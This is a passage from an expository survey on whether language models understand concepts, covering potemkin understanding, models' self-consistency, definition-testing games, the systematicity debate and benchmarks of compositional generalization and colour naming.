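if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

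A person who answers every question in the keystone correctly must therefore have the correct interpretation.

This guarantee does not extend to language models, because their interpretations may lie outside Fₕ. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f\* on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. Any text on which the two differ is a potemkin.

The earlier example of "red" had eight types of object and 256 possible rules for the word. Suppose people only ever take the word to mean "red", "round" or "shiny". Then the single question of whether a dull red brick is "red" is a keystone, because only the correct rule includes the brick. But suppose a model could have learned any of the 256 rules. Of these, 128 include the brick, and 127 of those are wrong about some other type of object. The same right answer would therefore prove that a person understands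 the word but be very weak evidence that the model does.

Human exams would be valid for models if models misunderstood concepts only in ways that people do. Without that assumption, a model's exam score, like any held-out score, predicts only how well the model will do on more questions of the same kind.

### An alternating rhyme

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), nine concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time.

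The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- **Classifying:** judge whether something is an example of the concept.
- **Generating:** produce an example that meets extra conditions, such as a given theme or word.
- **Editing:** change or complete something so that it becomes an example, or stops being one.

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line of a poem whose first, second and fourth lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost". It chose "soft", although it recognised when asked that "soft" does not rhyme with "out". The researchers think no human would give this combination of answers.

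They measured such failures with a potemkin rate, which counts only concepts that the model had defined correctly. Over all the models, the rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The last two figures are simply the share of wrong answers. Classifying is a yes-or-no task, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers to make guessing score 1:

potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

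An accuracy of 72.5 per cent gives 2 × 0.275 = 0.55. Someone who reads 0.55 as the share of wrong answers will think the models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they misclassified 27.5 per cent. Doubling the error rate also makes classification look like the models' weakest task, although they made fewer mistakes on it than on the other two.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models would do.

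### Slips and misunderstandings

The next table undoes the doubling and averages the seven models' error rates in each field.

| | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models were best at recognising examples from game theory and worst at constructing them. One explanation is that the construction tasks were hard for reasons other than the concept itself. A model might have to fill a 3 × 3 table with payoffs, all of them different, so that exactly four outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. A student could understand Pareto optimality and still get such a table wrong. Similarly, completing a haiku involves counting syllables, and a model may know how many a haiku has but miscount them.

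Such errors in execution probably explain some of the failures, but it is hard to tell how many. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, which should help it catch slips. In game theory it misclassified only 9 per cent of the examples, fewer than any other model. But across all three fields it failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, compared with 36 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason in this way.

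Another possible explanation for the 35 per cent error rate in classifying psychological biases is that a person who knew the definition might well have disagreed with some of the answers counted as correct. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a particular bias, and the majority decided the right answer.

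One of the published failures is debatable too. When asked for a line showing the spotlight effect, which is overestimating how much other people notice you, a model wrote about feeling that all eyes are on you while knowing that they probably aren't. The researchers marked this wrong, presumably because the speaker is aware of the bias, but people can have a bias and know about it. A clearer failure was a model's line for the sunk cost fallacy, in which the speaker refuses to waste any more time on an argument. Someone committing that fallacy would keep arguing because of the time already spent.

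### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a stable but wrong interpretation of it, or no stable interpretation. To distinguish these cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept. They again doubled the share of cases in which the model disagreed with its earlier answer, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than guessing.

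The average incoherence score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted their own answers 11 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64, or 32 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.04, or 2 per cent.

High incoherence is also a problem for the framework, because the definition of potemkin understanding assumes that a model has an interpretation, a function that always gives the same text the same value. A model that calls a poem a haiku when writing it and denies this when grading it has no such function, at least for that poem. In such cases it may be more accurate to say that the model uses the concept unreliably than that it has a strange concept of its own.

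Another test started with questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers had it write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and grade its own answers. They also had it write versions of the answers that contained a mistake, and grade those. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that the two were third cousins, and then marked that answer wrong when grading it.

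The models' grades differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time, which the researchers doubled to 0.62. They call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate because the test does not detect cases where a model accepts its own wrong answers. But it is a lower bound only if every mismatch comes from a misunderstanding. The rate also rises when a model fails to insert a real mistake or overlooks one when grading.

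### Students who pass without understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues assumed that anyone who can clearly define a concept can also use it. They did not give their tasks to people, and instead supported the assumption with selected failures that they thought no human would make. Research on teaching gives reason to doubt the assumption.

The physicist David Hestenes suspected that students were learning to solve exam problems without grasping the concepts behind them. To find out, he and his graduate student Ibrahim Halloun wrote the multiple-choice test now known as the Force Concept Inventory (APM Reports, 2014). Eric Mazur, who taught introductory physics at Harvard, read about their results in 1990 and recalls one of them in *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (Mazur, 2007). After a couple of months of physics, all students could recite Newton's third law, that two objects exert equal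 and opposite forces on each other, and most could use it in calculations. Yet many firmly believed that when a heavy truck and a light car collide, the truck exerts the larger force.

Mazur did not expect this of his own students. When he gave them the test, one asked whether to answer according to what he had taught them or how they thought about these things.

In 1991 Eric Mazur put two questions about electric circuits in the same exam. One was about what happens when someone closes a switch and required only a basic understanding of circuits. The other was a standard calculation that most physicists would consider harder. About 52 per cent of the students did roughly equally well on both, 39 per cent did substantially worse on the conceptual question, and 9 per cent did worse on the calculation. Some got full marks for the calculation and none for the conceptual question. More than 40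 per cent thought that closing the switch would not change the current through the battery.

More practice at calculation does not seem to fix this. The students in Kim and Pak's (2002) *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* estimated that they had solved about 1,500 physics problems on average, yet they still had many of the well-known difficulties with basic mechanics. Those who had solved more problems understood the concepts little better. *Exploring the connection between problem solving and conceptual understanding in Physics* found no correlation between solving a calculation and understanding the concepts behind it, though only among low-performing students.

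Research in mathematics education offers a closer comparison because it includes students who know the definition. In *Prospective Teachers' Images and Definitions*, Tsamir and Ovodenko asked future mathematics teachers about inflection points, where a curve changes from bending one way to bending the other. Even some who defined the term correctly used a different criterion to solve problems, such as looking for the place "where the graph bends".

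Researchers explain such results by distinguishing the concept definition, the words used to define a concept, from the concept image, everything a person associates with it. Asghari, in *Surprises from mathematics education research*, discusses a 2004 study in which Barbara Edwards and Michael Ward interviewed eight students of abstract algebra. The students had the written definitions in front of them throughout. Ward had expected them to rely on the definitions, because the terms were new and had no everyday associations to mislead them. Instead, they treated an unfamiliar kind of multiplication like one they already knew, such as multiplying out brackets.

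Alcock and Simpson, in *Interactions between defining, explaining and classifying*, come closest to testing people as Mancoridis and colleagues tested models. They asked 132 first-year students at a leading British university to classify 15 number sequences as increasing, decreasing, both or neither. The students had learned the formal definitions four weeks earlier. A group of 27 who studied the definitions again immediately before the task still misclassified an average of 3.2 sequences. Among the students who had to define or explain the terms themselves, the quality of their answers correlated only weakly (0.34) with how well they classified the sequences.

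The models misclassified 27.5 per cent of their examples. We can't compare this directly with the students' figure, because the students had four options for each sequence and some sequences were deliberately odd, such as 3, 3, 3, 3. Still, people clearly can know a definition and often misapply it.

So a definition is not a keystone for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it may be failing in a way that people do too. Mancoridis and colleagues recognise that a keystone may need more questions. When they required four correct classifications as well as a correct definition, the share of concepts for which a model got ten more classifications right rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They consider this a modest gain, but ten in a row is a demanding standard, which a model that was right 91 per cent of the time would meet only about 40 per cent of the time.

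The framework is better supported than the choice of definitions as keystones. It depends on human mistakes following patterns, and the physics students' mistakes did. When more than 40 per cent of a class share one false belief about a battery, a teacher can write a question to detect it. But in an earlier study by Alcock and Simpson, some students classified sequences in ways that fitted no single criterion, even with the definitions in view. For such students, there may be no small set of questions that proves understanding.

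The warning about exams holds even if people are unreliable. Examiners have had a long time to learn how students go wrong, and they write their questions to catch those mistakes. Even if the questions catch every common human misunderstanding, they may miss one that only models have.

### Consistent and wrong

Developers increasingly have models check their own work. A model may write a program and then review it, or give medical advice and then check it for missing warnings. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how consistently models apply a concept between producing an answer and judging it. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts, in 3,951 tests overall.

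In one kind of test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then has to solve the new question. In another, it gives an example of a concept and then judges whether it is one. Since guessing succeeds more often on some tests than on others, the researchers adjusted the scores:

self-consistency = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance).

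On a yes-or-no test, a model that agrees with itself 90 per cent of the time scores (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, the reverse of the scale for potemkin rates.

The models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples but only 0.40 on the "none of the above" test. Scores also varied greatly between models. When asked to produce something that was *not* an example of a concept and then judge it, GPT-5 scored 0.91 and Mistral Large scored −0.44, which is worse than guessing. Randomness does not seem to explain much of this, since repeating a test usually gave the same result.

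Self-consistency may be a poor basis for choosing a model that must check its own work, because Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models reproduced more medical mistakes. They used a collection of mistakes that models had made in realistic medical cases and that physicians had confirmed. The pattern held after they allowed for each model's performance on ordinary medical exam questions. They estimate that a model whose self-consistency is 0.25 higher has about 32 per cent higher odds of reproducing a given mistake.

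That estimate is a correlation across only ten models. Within a single model, mistakes were not more common on the concepts it applied more consistently. The link also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of the twelve tests, which measures whether a model will give an answer with incomplete reasoning and then approve it. That behaviour resembles a common mistake in the medical cases, where a model gives broadly sensible advice but omits the signs that should send a patient to hospital. The researchers acknowledge that a general tendency to say "yes" may also have raised some models' consistency scores. The result is therefore weak evidence that consistency makes a model more prone to mistakes.

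Consistency does not protect a model from such failures, as we should expect. A poet who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will write such poems and approve every one of them, and so be consistent but always wrong. In the notation of the framework, consistency means that the same f is used in writing and in checking, whether or not f = f\*. Gemini 2.0 came close to this in the earlier experiment. It disagreed with itself about only 8 per cent of its game-theory examples, yet it failed every time it had to construct examples that met set conditions.

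A model can catch a mistake by rechecking its work only if its judgement disagrees with what it wrote. GPT-4o could have corrected its poem, because it correctly judged that "soft" does not rhyme with "out". Self-contradiction can therefore suggest that a model has some knowledge it failed to use. We still expect someone who has a concept to be consistent, but inferential-role accounts also require them to draw the right conclusions.

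### The Counterexample Game

Philosophers test definitions by looking for cases that a definition gets wrong. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back what you owe. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a weapon to a friend who has gone mad since lending it to you. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models test definitions this way. One copy of a model tries to find a counterexample to a definition, another repairs the definition, and the process starts again. To do well, a model has to notice where a definition departs from the way people use the word.

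Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple starting definitions for 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One defined a game as an activity done for fun. A model generated the counterexample of a stressed professional poker player, who is playing a game without enjoying it. All five human judges (the two researchers and three philosophy graduate students) accepted the counterexample.

The human judges considered 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's 60 counterexamples valid on average, while Opus, acting as a judge, accepted 60 per cent. One rejected counterexample was aimed at a definition that says neighbours live close to each other. It described a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away, but the judges replied that two miles can be close in the country. The human judges often disagreed with one another, so there was no agreed set of right answers. But when a human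 judge and Opus disagreed, Opus was nearly always more lenient.

In longer games of 50 rounds, three models from different companies took turns at random. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average. Opus judged that they became slightly more accurate over the first two rounds and then stopped improving. It accepted 48 per cent of the counterexamples at the start and 9 per cent at the end. Good counterexamples presumably become harder to find as a definition improves, but the models had to supply one in every round. By the end, most repairs addressed faults that did not exist, and the definitions had turned into lists of special cases. Some conditions also came and went, such as the requirement that an expert must understand principles, which appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds when Opus played alone.

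Nobody has had people play the game under the same rules. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers improve their definitions, but over much longer periods. People might also run out of good ideas after two rounds if they had to produce 50 counterexamples in a row.

A model that cannot define a concept well may still have it. Wittgenstein argued that games, for example, share no single defining feature and are related only by overlapping similarities. If he was right, every definition of "game" will have counterexamples, yet people who cannot define the word use it without difficulty.

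## Combining known concepts in new ways

Someone who knows the words "purple" and "cactus" can understand "purple cactus" without having seen one. Most tests described so far examined one concept at a time, so a model could pass them and still fail to combine two concepts.

### Productivity, systematicity and compositionality

A language is productive if its speakers can build and understand indefinitely many sentences from a limited stock of words and rules. For example, they can keep extending "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". A speaker's abilities are systematic if a speaker who understands some sentences also understands others made of the same parts. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl", for instance, also understand "the girl loves John". A language is compositional if each word contributes about the same meaning to every sentence it appears in,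 though idioms such as "kick the bucket" are exceptions.

A language can have some of these properties without the others. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with two names, one relation and only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Speakers who know all four are systematic, but the language is not productive. If the speakers used an unrelated whistle for each of the four facts, they could still report them all, but the whistles would not be compositional.

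### The argument from systematicity

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A phrase book might teach you to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without teaching you to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps. The argument then moves from language to thought:

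1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts, arranged differently.
3. A neural network consists of units that activate one another. Nothing about this design ensures that a network with a unit for the first thought also has one for the second.
4. So the design of neural networks does not explain why thought is systematic.

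Fodor and Pylyshyn expected the same of animals. They would be surprised by a creature that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle but never learn the reverse. They also applied the argument to inference, saying that a network could conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" but fail to do so when the sentence also mentioned Susan.

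They did not deny that a network could behave systematically. A network can run a program that manipulates symbols, just as an ordinary computer's circuits do. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) describes the resulting dilemma for people who regard networks as a rival theory of the mind. If networks cannot explain systematicity, the theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by running a language of thought, the theory is not a rival.

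Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, replied that the argument, if sound, would also show that networks running symbolic programs cannot combine concepts, since it contains no exception for them. Everyone agrees that this conclusion is false. Chalmers traced the mistake to the assumption that a network stores each concept in a fixed place. In a network built by Jeffrey Elman, the activity for "John" depended on the word's position in the sentence, so "Mary hit John" and "John hit Mary" produced different patterns.

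This reply shows that networks can represent structure, but not that training will make them do so. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that symbolic systems are systematic by default, although they admit that adding a rule against certain combinations can create gaps. For testing models, the 1988 argument is useful as a warning. We can assume that a person who understands one arrangement of some words also understands the others, but we have to check this in a network. The copies of BERT that could not tell "the doctor visited the lawyer" from "the lawyer visited the doctor" had the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

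### A red cube beside a blue ball

Suppose developers want to test whether a network can combine 10 colours with 10 shapes, which make 100 pairs. They train it on pictures of 80 pairs, with each colour appearing in eight shapes and each shape in eight colours, and hold back the other 20. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) points out that every colour and shape must appear in training, because otherwise the test would be about an unknown colour or shape. The developers then compare the network's accuracy on new pictures of the 80 familiar pairs with its accuracy on the 20 unfamiliar ones.

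If each picture contains a single object, the network can pass by recognising colours and shapes separately. But recognising them separately won't distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball, because both pictures contain red, blue, a cube and a ball. The problem of working out which colour belongs to which shape is called the binding problem.

One solution, which Paul Smolensky proposed in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, is to multiply representations instead of adding them. Let red be (1, 0), blue (0, 1), cube (1, 0) and ball (0, 1). Adding all four gives (2, 2) for both pictures. If we instead multiply each number for an object's colour by each number for its shape, every object gets four numbers, and adding up the objects gives a different result for each picture:

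| Picture | Red × cube | Red × ball | Blue × cube | Blue × ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue ball | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue cube, red ball | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The multiplication rule also provides a code for a red ball before the network encounters one. However, the code grows quickly as properties are added. Ten colours and ten shapes need 100 numbers, and adding ten textures brings the total to 1,000.

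People occasionally get binding wrong too. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt flashed coloured letters for a fraction of a second to people, who sometimes reported the colour of one letter with the shape of another. But people rarely make this mistake when they have time to look.

### Captions made of the same words

Winoground, published in 2022, tests binding in ordinary pictures. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores how well each caption fits each picture. On the strictest measure, it passes an item if both correct matches score higher than both incorrect ones. Random scores would pass 16.7 per cent of items, because four of the 24 possible orders of the four scores put the two correct matches on top. People passed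 85.5 per cent.

Models that match pictures with captions do worse than guessing. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 8.75 per cent for CLIP and 13.25 per cent for SigLIP 2-Giant, a newer and larger model. This is probably because the models represent the two captions almost identically, so whichever picture fits the words slightly better gets the higher score with both captions. CLIP's detailed results support this explanation. It chose the right caption for both pictures in 31.25 per cent of items, slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the right picture for both captions in only 11 per cent.

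Some items are difficult for other reasons, for instance because the crucial detail is tiny. But CLIP still passed only 9.36 per cent of the 171 items chosen to exclude such difficulties.

Chatbots that accept pictures can answer questions about them instead of giving scores. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) turned the captions in part of Winoground into yes-or-no questions. LLaVA, a small model, was right 90 per cent of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 14 per cent when it was "no". One would expect this pattern from a model that mainly checks whether the things mentioned are in the picture. Qwen2-VL, also small, did better, with 77 and 52 per cent.

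*The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes the gains of early large models such as GPT-4V as limited. Later in 2025, however, Yinglun Zhu and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 had surpassed the human score. Their procedure assumed that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two pictures, which makes the task easier because there are only two ways to pair them. The human score came from the original, harder procedure. Still, GPT-4.1, which is now an old model, could evidently often tell which arrangement of the words fitted which picture.

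### Jumping twice

In Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni's 2018 SCAN test, a network has to translate written commands such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK and "jump and run" into JUMP RUN. When the researchers split the commands into training and test sets at random, the best network got more than 99 per cent of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "look and run". These networks got only about 1 per cent of new commands such as "jump twice" right.

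*-CFQ* (2020), which tested networks on questions for a database, found that more training data of the same kind kept improving results on new combinations, but they remained a challenge at every training size. SCAN is no longer hard. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues gave a language model 14 worked examples of how to break a command into simpler ones, and the model got at least 99 per cent right, even on commands that required longer outputs than the examples. The model may have been trained on SCAN, which had been public for four years.

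In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried to teach a network the general skill of combining words. They used small invented languages whose sentences stand for rows of coloured discs. If "dax" means a red disc, "dax blicket" three red discs and "kiki" a green disc, then "kiki blicket" should mean three green discs. They trained a transformer on 100,000 such languages. The meanings of the words changed from one language to the next, so the network could not memorise them and had to infer them from the examples given in each language. They call this method meta-learning for compositionality.

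The network got 82.4 per cent of the answers right on new languages, compared with 80.7 per cent for the 25 people tested and 58 per cent for GPT-4. This version of the network had also been trained on people's answers, including their typical mistakes, which helps explain why its score was so close to theirs. Another version, trained only on correct answers, was reported to be perfectly systematic.

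Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that second version further. They kept the example sentences from Lake and Baroni's test but randomly generated 100 new questions, and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

One failure involved a question very similar to one the network could answer. In these languages, one word means "surround", another "after" and a third "thrice". If X is a colour word that the examples show only by itself, and A is another colour word, then "A surround X after X thrice" should produce the row X X X A X A. The network could answer "X surround X after X thrice", but when A replaced the first X, it was right only 46 per cent of the time. Its accuracy also varied with the colour X stood for, from 16 per cent for yellow to 62 per cent for green. When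 the researchers shuffled the order of the examples, as Lake had suggested, overall accuracy rose to 64 per cent.

The network also could not learn rules outside the range it had practised. In training, every rule produced between two and eight discs. The network could learn a word for "repeat three times" but not one for "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". When the researchers retrained it without rules that produced four discs, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times" either.

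Nobody has tested people on these additional questions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and it is hard to imagine an adult who can learn "three times" and "five times" but not "four times". Meta-learning clearly taught the network something about combining words, since the network could use a word in combinations missing from the examples. But the ability it learned was not general enough for us to assume it would succeed on the next combination.

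They also object that Lake and Baroni's experiment concerns behaviour, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why there are no minds with arbitrary gaps. Explaining why a model succeeds would help testers too, since they can try only some of the combinations.

### Three changes at once

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same training method to puzzles on coloured grids. In each puzzle, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a certain neighbour each trigger a change. For example, L-shaped objects might move down a cell, green objects might flip, and objects near a grey diagonal might grow upwards. The solver is given six examples of single changes and six of two changes together, and must then apply all three at once.

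After meta-learning, a network with 5.7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, got 78.3 per cent of the test grids exactly right. GPT-4o got 1.0 per cent, Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.7 per cent and o3-mini 0.5 per cent. When the examples showed all three changes together, o3-mini got 64 per cent right, so part of the difficulty was combining the changes. In over 30 per cent of its errors on the harder version, it made only one of the three changes.

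The comparison favours the small network, which had practised on about 83,000 puzzles in the same format, though never with the triple combinations in the test. The language models were seeing the format for the first time, and o3-mini ran at low reasoning effort. A specialised model that had won the 2024 ARC Prize got 0.7 per cent right at first, but 78.2 per cent after brief further training on the examples included in the test puzzles. So a larger model could also combine the changes after some practice. All three general-purpose models are also much less capable than current ones.

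The small network needed examples of paired changes to learn how the parts go together, even when it had examples of each change on its own. Averaged over four versions of the experiment, it got 86.7 per cent right with both kinds of example, 75.3 per cent without the single changes, and 21.0 per cent without the pairs.

### Which combinations training has to include

Two studies from 2025 appear to disagree about whether larger training sets help because they increased different things. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, added more pictures of the same pairs of concepts and concluded that more data is not enough. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) added more combinations and reached the opposite conclusion, as their title states: *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*.

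Uselis and colleagues used grids of pairs like the one with colours and shapes. In their simplest experiment, each property had three values, and every value appeared with two of the three values of the other property. Networks recognised familiar pairs almost perfectly, but on new pairs their accuracy at naming handwritten digits, for example, fell by about 78 points to roughly 22 per cent, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three digits. This makes sense if the networks had learned to use colour as evidence against a digit. A network trained without any red 7s can lower its training error by treating red as a sign that the digit is not 7.

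With four times as many pictures, the gap was still 60 to 80 points. But each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other in that experiment, so a network could use colour as a shortcut to the digit, and more pictures of the same pairs would not expose the shortcut. The result shows that extra pictures cannot make up for missing combinations, but not how much they help when the combinations are varied.

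Training on more combinations did help. When training covered between a quarter and three quarters of the possible pairs, accuracy on new pairs reached 60 to 80 per cent, and with more than three quarters it exceeded 90 per cent on most of the datasets. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* found that more combinations also helped image generators, and helped them more than extra pictures of each combination did.

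The networks that did well represented pairs in an orderly way. The activity for a red cube was close to the sum of one pattern for red and one for cube. When this holds exactly, a network can work out new pairs by arithmetic:

blue cube = red cube − red ball + blue ball.

On the right-hand side, red and ball cancel out, which leaves blue and cube. Uselis and colleagues proved that with such representations, learning two combinations per value can be enough to handle the rest, provided the patterns are sufficiently independent. With 10 colours and 10 shapes, a model could learn 20 pairs and handle the other 80. CLIP and another large image model, DINOv2, have this structure only in part. CLIP did best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes.

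Redhardt and colleagues gave networks tasks that each combined several modules from a fixed set. Choosing three modules out of 16, for example, gives 560 combinations. As the researchers increased the number of different training tasks and the size of the networks, performance on new combinations became almost perfect, with an R² between 0.95 and 1.00 depending on how they described the task to the network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The researchers also proved that a network can handle all the combinations without storing each one, using a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

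This success depended on what the training tasks covered. A network cannot learn a module that never appears in them. The modules also have to be linked, which means the tasks cannot split them into groups that never appear together. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) adds that when a model applies modules one after another, training should include each module in the positions where it will be needed. The table below applies the main conditions to the 10 colours and 10 shapes.

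| Pairs in training | New pairs |
|---|---|
| Each colour with one shape (10 pairs) | Failure is likely, because colour and shape always go together |
| Every colour except green, with every shape (90 pairs) | Failure on green things |
| Five colours with five shapes, and the other five with the other five (50 pairs) | Failure is likely, because nothing links the two groups |
| Each colour with two shapes, all linked (20 pairs) | Success is possible if the network represents pairs as sums |
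| Each colour with eight shapes (80 pairs) | Success is likely |

Natural training data has many more gaps than the data in the last row. Uselis and colleagues found that plausible combinations such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" appear rarely or never in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web pictures.

Uselis and colleagues studied additive representations using pictures with a single object. If a network represented a scene with several objects by adding them up in the same way, it could not distinguish a red cube beside a blue ball from a blue cube beside a red ball. A network that does well with single objects may therefore still fail at binding, which means keeping track of which properties belong to which object.

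### Small elephants and fake guns

Colours and shapes combine in the simplest possible way, since a red cube is anything that is both red and a cube. Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is "brown cow", which is true of a thing if and only if it is brown and a cow. Linguists call such adjectives intersective. Many adjectives work differently:

| Phrase | Is it the thing named? | Does the adjective still apply under a wider word? |
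|---|---|---|
| Red ball | Yes, it is a ball | Yes, it is a red toy |
| Small elephant | Yes, it is an elephant | No, it is not a small animal |
| Fake gun | Usually not a gun | No, it may be a real toy |

"Small" and "fake" can still be compositional, because an adjective can make the same contribution every time even though the result depends on the noun. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest that "good" means roughly "answering to the relevant interest in" whatever the noun names, so a good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed. We therefore know something about a good flurg without knowing what a flurg is. Similarly, "small" can mean "small for a thing of that kind" wherever it appears.

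The effect of "fake" is less predictable. A fake banknote is not money, but a fake designer watch tells the time, and most people would call it a watch. Judging such cases requires knowing what makes something a watch or a banknote and which of those features "fake" removes. Given the phrase "fake gun", a model that combined concepts only by looking for overlap would search for things that are both fake and guns, and would usually find none.

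In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* (2024), Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim tested language models on questions like the one in the title, including some about adjective–noun pairs that were probably new to both people and models. When a short context settled the answer, the largest models gave the same answers as people, even for new pairs. Without a context, people often disagree, so the researchers compared the spread of answers from models and people. The best model matched the human spread for at most 75 per cent of the pairs.

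The successes with new pairs are good evidence that the models were not relying only on memorised phrases. The remaining mismatches are harder to interpret, because a model may combine the words properly but have a different concept from people of what a watch must do to count as a watch.

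## Shades, idioms and changes of context

The word "red" covers a range of shades that pass gradually into pink, orange and brown. It stands for different colours when applied to hair, wine and paint, and in "the company is in the red" it doesn't stand for a colour. People can handle these uses but sometimes differ in how they do so, which makes it harder to say what a model should do.

### Blurred edges

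In §66 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein claims that games share no defining feature, and he tells the reader to look at actual games instead of assuming they must have something in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Patience has no second player. In §67 he compares the similarities between games to those between relatives, who may share a build, a walk or an eye colour, though no one trait is common to the whole family.

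A simple rule can produce this pattern. Suppose an activity counts as a game if it has at least two of three features: rules, competition and fun. One game may have only rules and competition, another only competition and fun, and another only rules and fun. Any two of them share a feature, but no feature belongs to all three. This invented category has a sharp border, so family resemblance is not the same as vagueness. "Red" is the opposite case, because red things share a colour but nobody can say exactly where red stops. "Game" seems both to be vague and to lack a common feature.

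Gottlob Frege compared a concept to an area, and said that an area without clear boundaries is not an area at all. Wittgenstein replies in §71 that saying "Stand roughly there" while pointing may be all anyone needs. He thinks we explain "game" in much the same way, by giving examples and intending the learner to take them in a particular sense, and he denies that this is a poor substitute for a definition. If he is right, people who learn a word from examples need not end up with a hidden definition.

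Vague words make a test harder to mark. Suppose 60 per cent of people call a paint sample red and 40 per cent call it pink. Two people picked at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, of the time. A model that always answers "red" will agree with 60 per cent of people, the highest rate possible. But someone who has mastered the word also knows that this sample is a poor example of red, and a test with a single right answer doesn't measure that. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that language models divide things into roughly the same categories as people but miss finer distinctions within them, such as how much more typical of birds a robin is than a penguin.

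### Colours on chips, cubes and sofas

Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, showed plain coloured squares to six small open models that can answer questions about pictures. They began by asking for a one-word name for each of the 330 colour chips that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay had used in a classic study of colour words. They had a record of the names people give to 111 strong, typical colours, and for the full set they compared the models with two computer programs that predict human colour names.

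| Model | Typical colours, compared with people | All 330 colours, compared with each program |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V | 100.0% | 77.5% and 76.2% |
| Molmo | 98.1% | 81.6% and 83.1% |
| JanusPro | 98.1% | 80.9% and 81.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 94.2% | 73.8% and 70.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 87.5% | 63.7% and 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | 82.7% | 64.7% and 64.7% |

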